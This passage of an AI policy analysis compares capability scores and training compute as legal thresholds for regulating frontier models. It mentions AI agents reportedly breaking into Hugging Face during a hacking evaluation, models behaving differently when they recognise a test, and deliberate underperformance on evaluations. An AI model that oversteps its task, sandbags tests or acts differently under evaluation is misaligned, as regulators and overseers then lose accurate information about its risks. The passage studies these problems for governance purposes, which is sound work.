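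Two other studies are harder to interpret. *FUSE* (2026) ranked 12 models by hazardous knowledge, by defence against harmful requests and by the severity of the harm in their answers. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.33 to 0.56, but none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so 12 models could not show whether the three measures are related. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on a general exam (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation fell to −0.03 after an adjustment for each model's and each language's average. That is evidence against language ability as the cause, but the adjustment also removes the differences between models, which a regulator wants to compare.

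Together, these results support using a general score to assess the risk of misuse, where the concern is what a model could help a person do. They give much less support for using it to predict whether a model will deceive its users or take harmful shortcuts.

### Specialised models

Some dangerous models may score low on every general test. AI tools for biology, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, can't answer law exam questions or repair software. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that these tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a general compute threshold misses them too. Specialized models are also appearing in computer security. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* mentions one from Microsoft, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

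The 2023 American executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which was a thousandth of the general threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense, because researchers had little evidence that more compute reliably makes these tools more capable, and such a low threshold could cover many developers. A general score cannot be adjusted in the same way, because a pass mark low enough to include a protein model would also include almost every chatbot. The law would therefore need a separate test for each field.

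### When the score arrives

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) accepts that regulating by capability would be more direct than regulating by compute. But people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment, when someone may already have stolen it or used it to cause harm.

Only some duties can wait for a test score. A developer has to protect the model's parameters from theft during training, because a later score can't undo a theft. Notifying the government before training also can't wait for a result. Safeguards for public users can wait until the model has been tested. In August 2026, for example, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, and released them only after two weeks of safety evaluation with outside partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

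Companies often use a new model themselves between training and release. Duties tied to a score calculated just before release would not cover this period, when the company's own staff and agents already have access to the model. Testing can also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking evaluation at the time, so a rule that depended on the result would have taken effect only after the damage.

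Developers can test unfinished versions of a model during training, but these tests understate what the finished model will do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

The alternative is to forecast the score from smaller models. A developer trains a series of them with increasing amounts of compute, draws a curve through their losses and extends it to the planned model. This works fairly well for loss but much less well for skills, where a small error in the forecast can become a large error in the score. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If the developer forecasts a 90% chance of success at each step, the model should complete 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of such tasks. If the true chance is 95%, it will complete about 60%.

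Hobbhahn and colleagues, who wrote the scoring proposal for the Joint Research Centre, call predicting capability from scaling laws "still elusive". Heim and Koessler take strong disagreement among forecasters as a sign that their predictions are unreliable.

A rough forecast can still justify temporary precautions. Suppose the legal threshold is 150 on the Epoch index, a developer expects its next model to score 146, and such forecasts have a standard error of 5 points. The chance of reaching the threshold is about 21%. A law could require strong security during training whenever that chance exceeds 10%, and lift the requirement if the finished model scores 140. The forecast can't settle the model's final legal status, and the standard error would have to come from a record of past forecasts that regulators could check.

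### Who gains from a low score

Companies normally want high scores, because customers and investors compare them, but a legal threshold gives a company near the line a reason to want a lower one. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to lower a score. The developer can make the model worse, either in general or on the one benchmark that lowers the total most, or it can leave the model unchanged and run the test badly, for example with poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it, and look for violations through statistical analysis and whistleblower reports. The proposal's detailed testing instructions, hidden questions and provision for the regulator to substitute a better result of its own also make deliberate underperformance harder.

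Hobbhahn and colleagues also rely on reputation to deter developers from lowering their scores, since a lower score makes a product look worse. This works well against large reductions but is weak near the threshold, where the reduction a company needs may be too small for customers to notice. In the Joint Research Centre's example, a model with an overall score of 1.10 could fall below the threshold of 0.99 by answering seven more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions wrongly, a drop of about 3.5 percentage points on that test. Reputation also doesn't deter a company from lowering the score of a model it keeps for internal use.

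A company might also report a modest score to the regulator while advertising a much higher one from a different test set-up. A law could count the highest score that a company publishes for a model, whoever ran the test. Companies might then publish fewer scores, and the public would know less about their models.

The detailed procedures work best for question-and-answer tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that tests of agents leave more room for deliberate underperformance, and scores on these tests seem to track hacking ability most closely. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

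Compute is harder to manipulate than a test score, which a company can lower in an afternoon. Distillation and more efficient training can reduce compute without much loss of ability, but they take substantial engineering work.

### Predictability

Companies need to know in advance which rules will apply to them. The Joint Research Centre proposal calls for updates every six months, so a company that begins a project a year before release would face two revisions before it finished. The regulator would also decide which benchmarks are widely accepted enough and cheap enough to use. These powers are sensible because benchmarks become outdated quickly, but they make it hard for companies to plan.

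Raising the threshold can also release a model from its duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some models to fall below it each time it rises. The EU's definition implies this because it refers to the most advanced models, but a model that could help with a cyberattack before the threshold rose can still do so afterwards.

Although people disagree about which operations to count, compute is more predictable because the developer chooses how much to use and later releases by other companies don't change that amount.

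| Premise | General capability score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Danger rises with it | Mostly for misuse, little for conduct; misses specialists | Similar in 2024, weaker now; also misses specialists |
| Known in time | Only as a forecast before training | Yes, as a close estimate |
| Withstands companies' interests | Poorly near the line | Fairly well, except for distillation |
| Predictable to apply | Only if the regulator freezes the test for long periods | Yes, once the counting rules are clear |

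A general score is clearly better than a compute count only for judging how dangerous a model is, and only because it reflects efficiency gains that a compute count does not. Since the two measures fail in different ways, most serious proposals combine them.

### A filter followed by tests

Heim and Koessler's two-stage design, which uses compute as an initial filter and then tests capability, solves much of the timing problem. The developer takes precautions from the start, such as notifying the regulator and securing the model, and may drop those that later tests show to be unnecessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also describes compute as "at best" an initial filter.

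The weakness is that nobody tests the models the filter misses. Much also depends on whether a law requires both signals or either one. Suppose a compute threshold flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, a set of capability tests flags 90% and 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 80% | 20% |
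| Tests alone | 90% | 10% |
| Both required | 72% | 2% |
| Either is enough | 98% | 28% |

Expensive duties should apply only to models that exceed both the compute threshold and the test-score threshold, because this spares nearly all the harmless models. Cheap duties, such as notification, can apply to models that exceed either one. In practice this either-or rule would catch fewer than 98% of dangerous models, because compute and general tests both tend to miss small, specialized models. It also costs more than requiring both, since every model has to take the tests.

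### A right to rebut

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, but Article 52(2) lets the developer argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler support this because compute is a crude proxy. This option makes the developer, who knows the model best, gather the evidence, and a company that isn't sure of its case can accept the duties instead.

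A rebuttal brings back the problem of incentives, because the company presents the test results and wants them to be low. A regulator would have good reason to run the tests itself or name the tester. General scores are also poor evidence that a model is harmless, since it can do badly on them and still be good at one dangerous task. A right to rebut can exempt a harmless model that used a lot of compute, but efficient models below the threshold still come into scope only if the Commission acts.

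### Tests that adjust the compute line

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global system that could stop very large training runs. It uses compute as the trigger and rejects capability tests for that role because no set of tests covers dangers that nobody has thought of. Broad capability tests would instead be used to adjust the compute threshold. Regulators would lower it when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models had needed.

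If an older model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a new one matched its ability with only 3 × 10²⁵, for example, the threshold could fall to 3 × 10²⁵. Companies would know the threshold before they started training. A single company would also gain less by underperforming on the tests, because its score would change the threshold for everyone instead of deciding whether its own model was covered. But regulators would need to know how much compute the most efficient developers use, which companies usually keep secret. The new threshold would also cover less efficient developers whose models are much weaker. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open which tests to use and recommend a large safety margin until testing improves.

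### The dual trigger

Joaquin Vanschoren, who co-wrote the scoring proposal, also wrote *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre. He argues that high capability is not the same as high risk, and that regulators should therefore test and classify models by both their general abilities and their demonstrated tendency to cause specific harms.

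Every model would first take inexpensive capability tests and short checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded the capability threshold would then take targeted tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models intended for high-risk fields would also take the targeted tests, whatever their general score. This rule would cover a model specialized in virology if its developer described its purpose honestly.

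A law that used both capability and harmful tendencies would have to say whether either one is enough to trigger legal duties. Vanschoren recommends "a combination" of the two, which could mean that a model must show both. But Vanschoren also wants safety tests to identify some models that are not among the most capable, which works only if a bad safety result is sufficient by itself.

The dual trigger responds to evidence that capability and conduct can diverge, but safety tests are less mature than capability tests. Vanschoren says the tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Vanschoren's example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which measures capability rather than conduct.

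Existing safety tests also give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues compared three of them on 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. That benchmark counts an unfinished task as safe whether the model refused or failed, so weak models can appear safe. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell safe records of agents' actions from unsafe ones, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

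R-Judge's main score is also easy to exploit. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. This matters more under a dual trigger than in research, because a good safety score would help a company avoid legal duties as well as please customers. Concern for their reputation discourages companies from looking less capable, but it would encourage them to look safer than they are.
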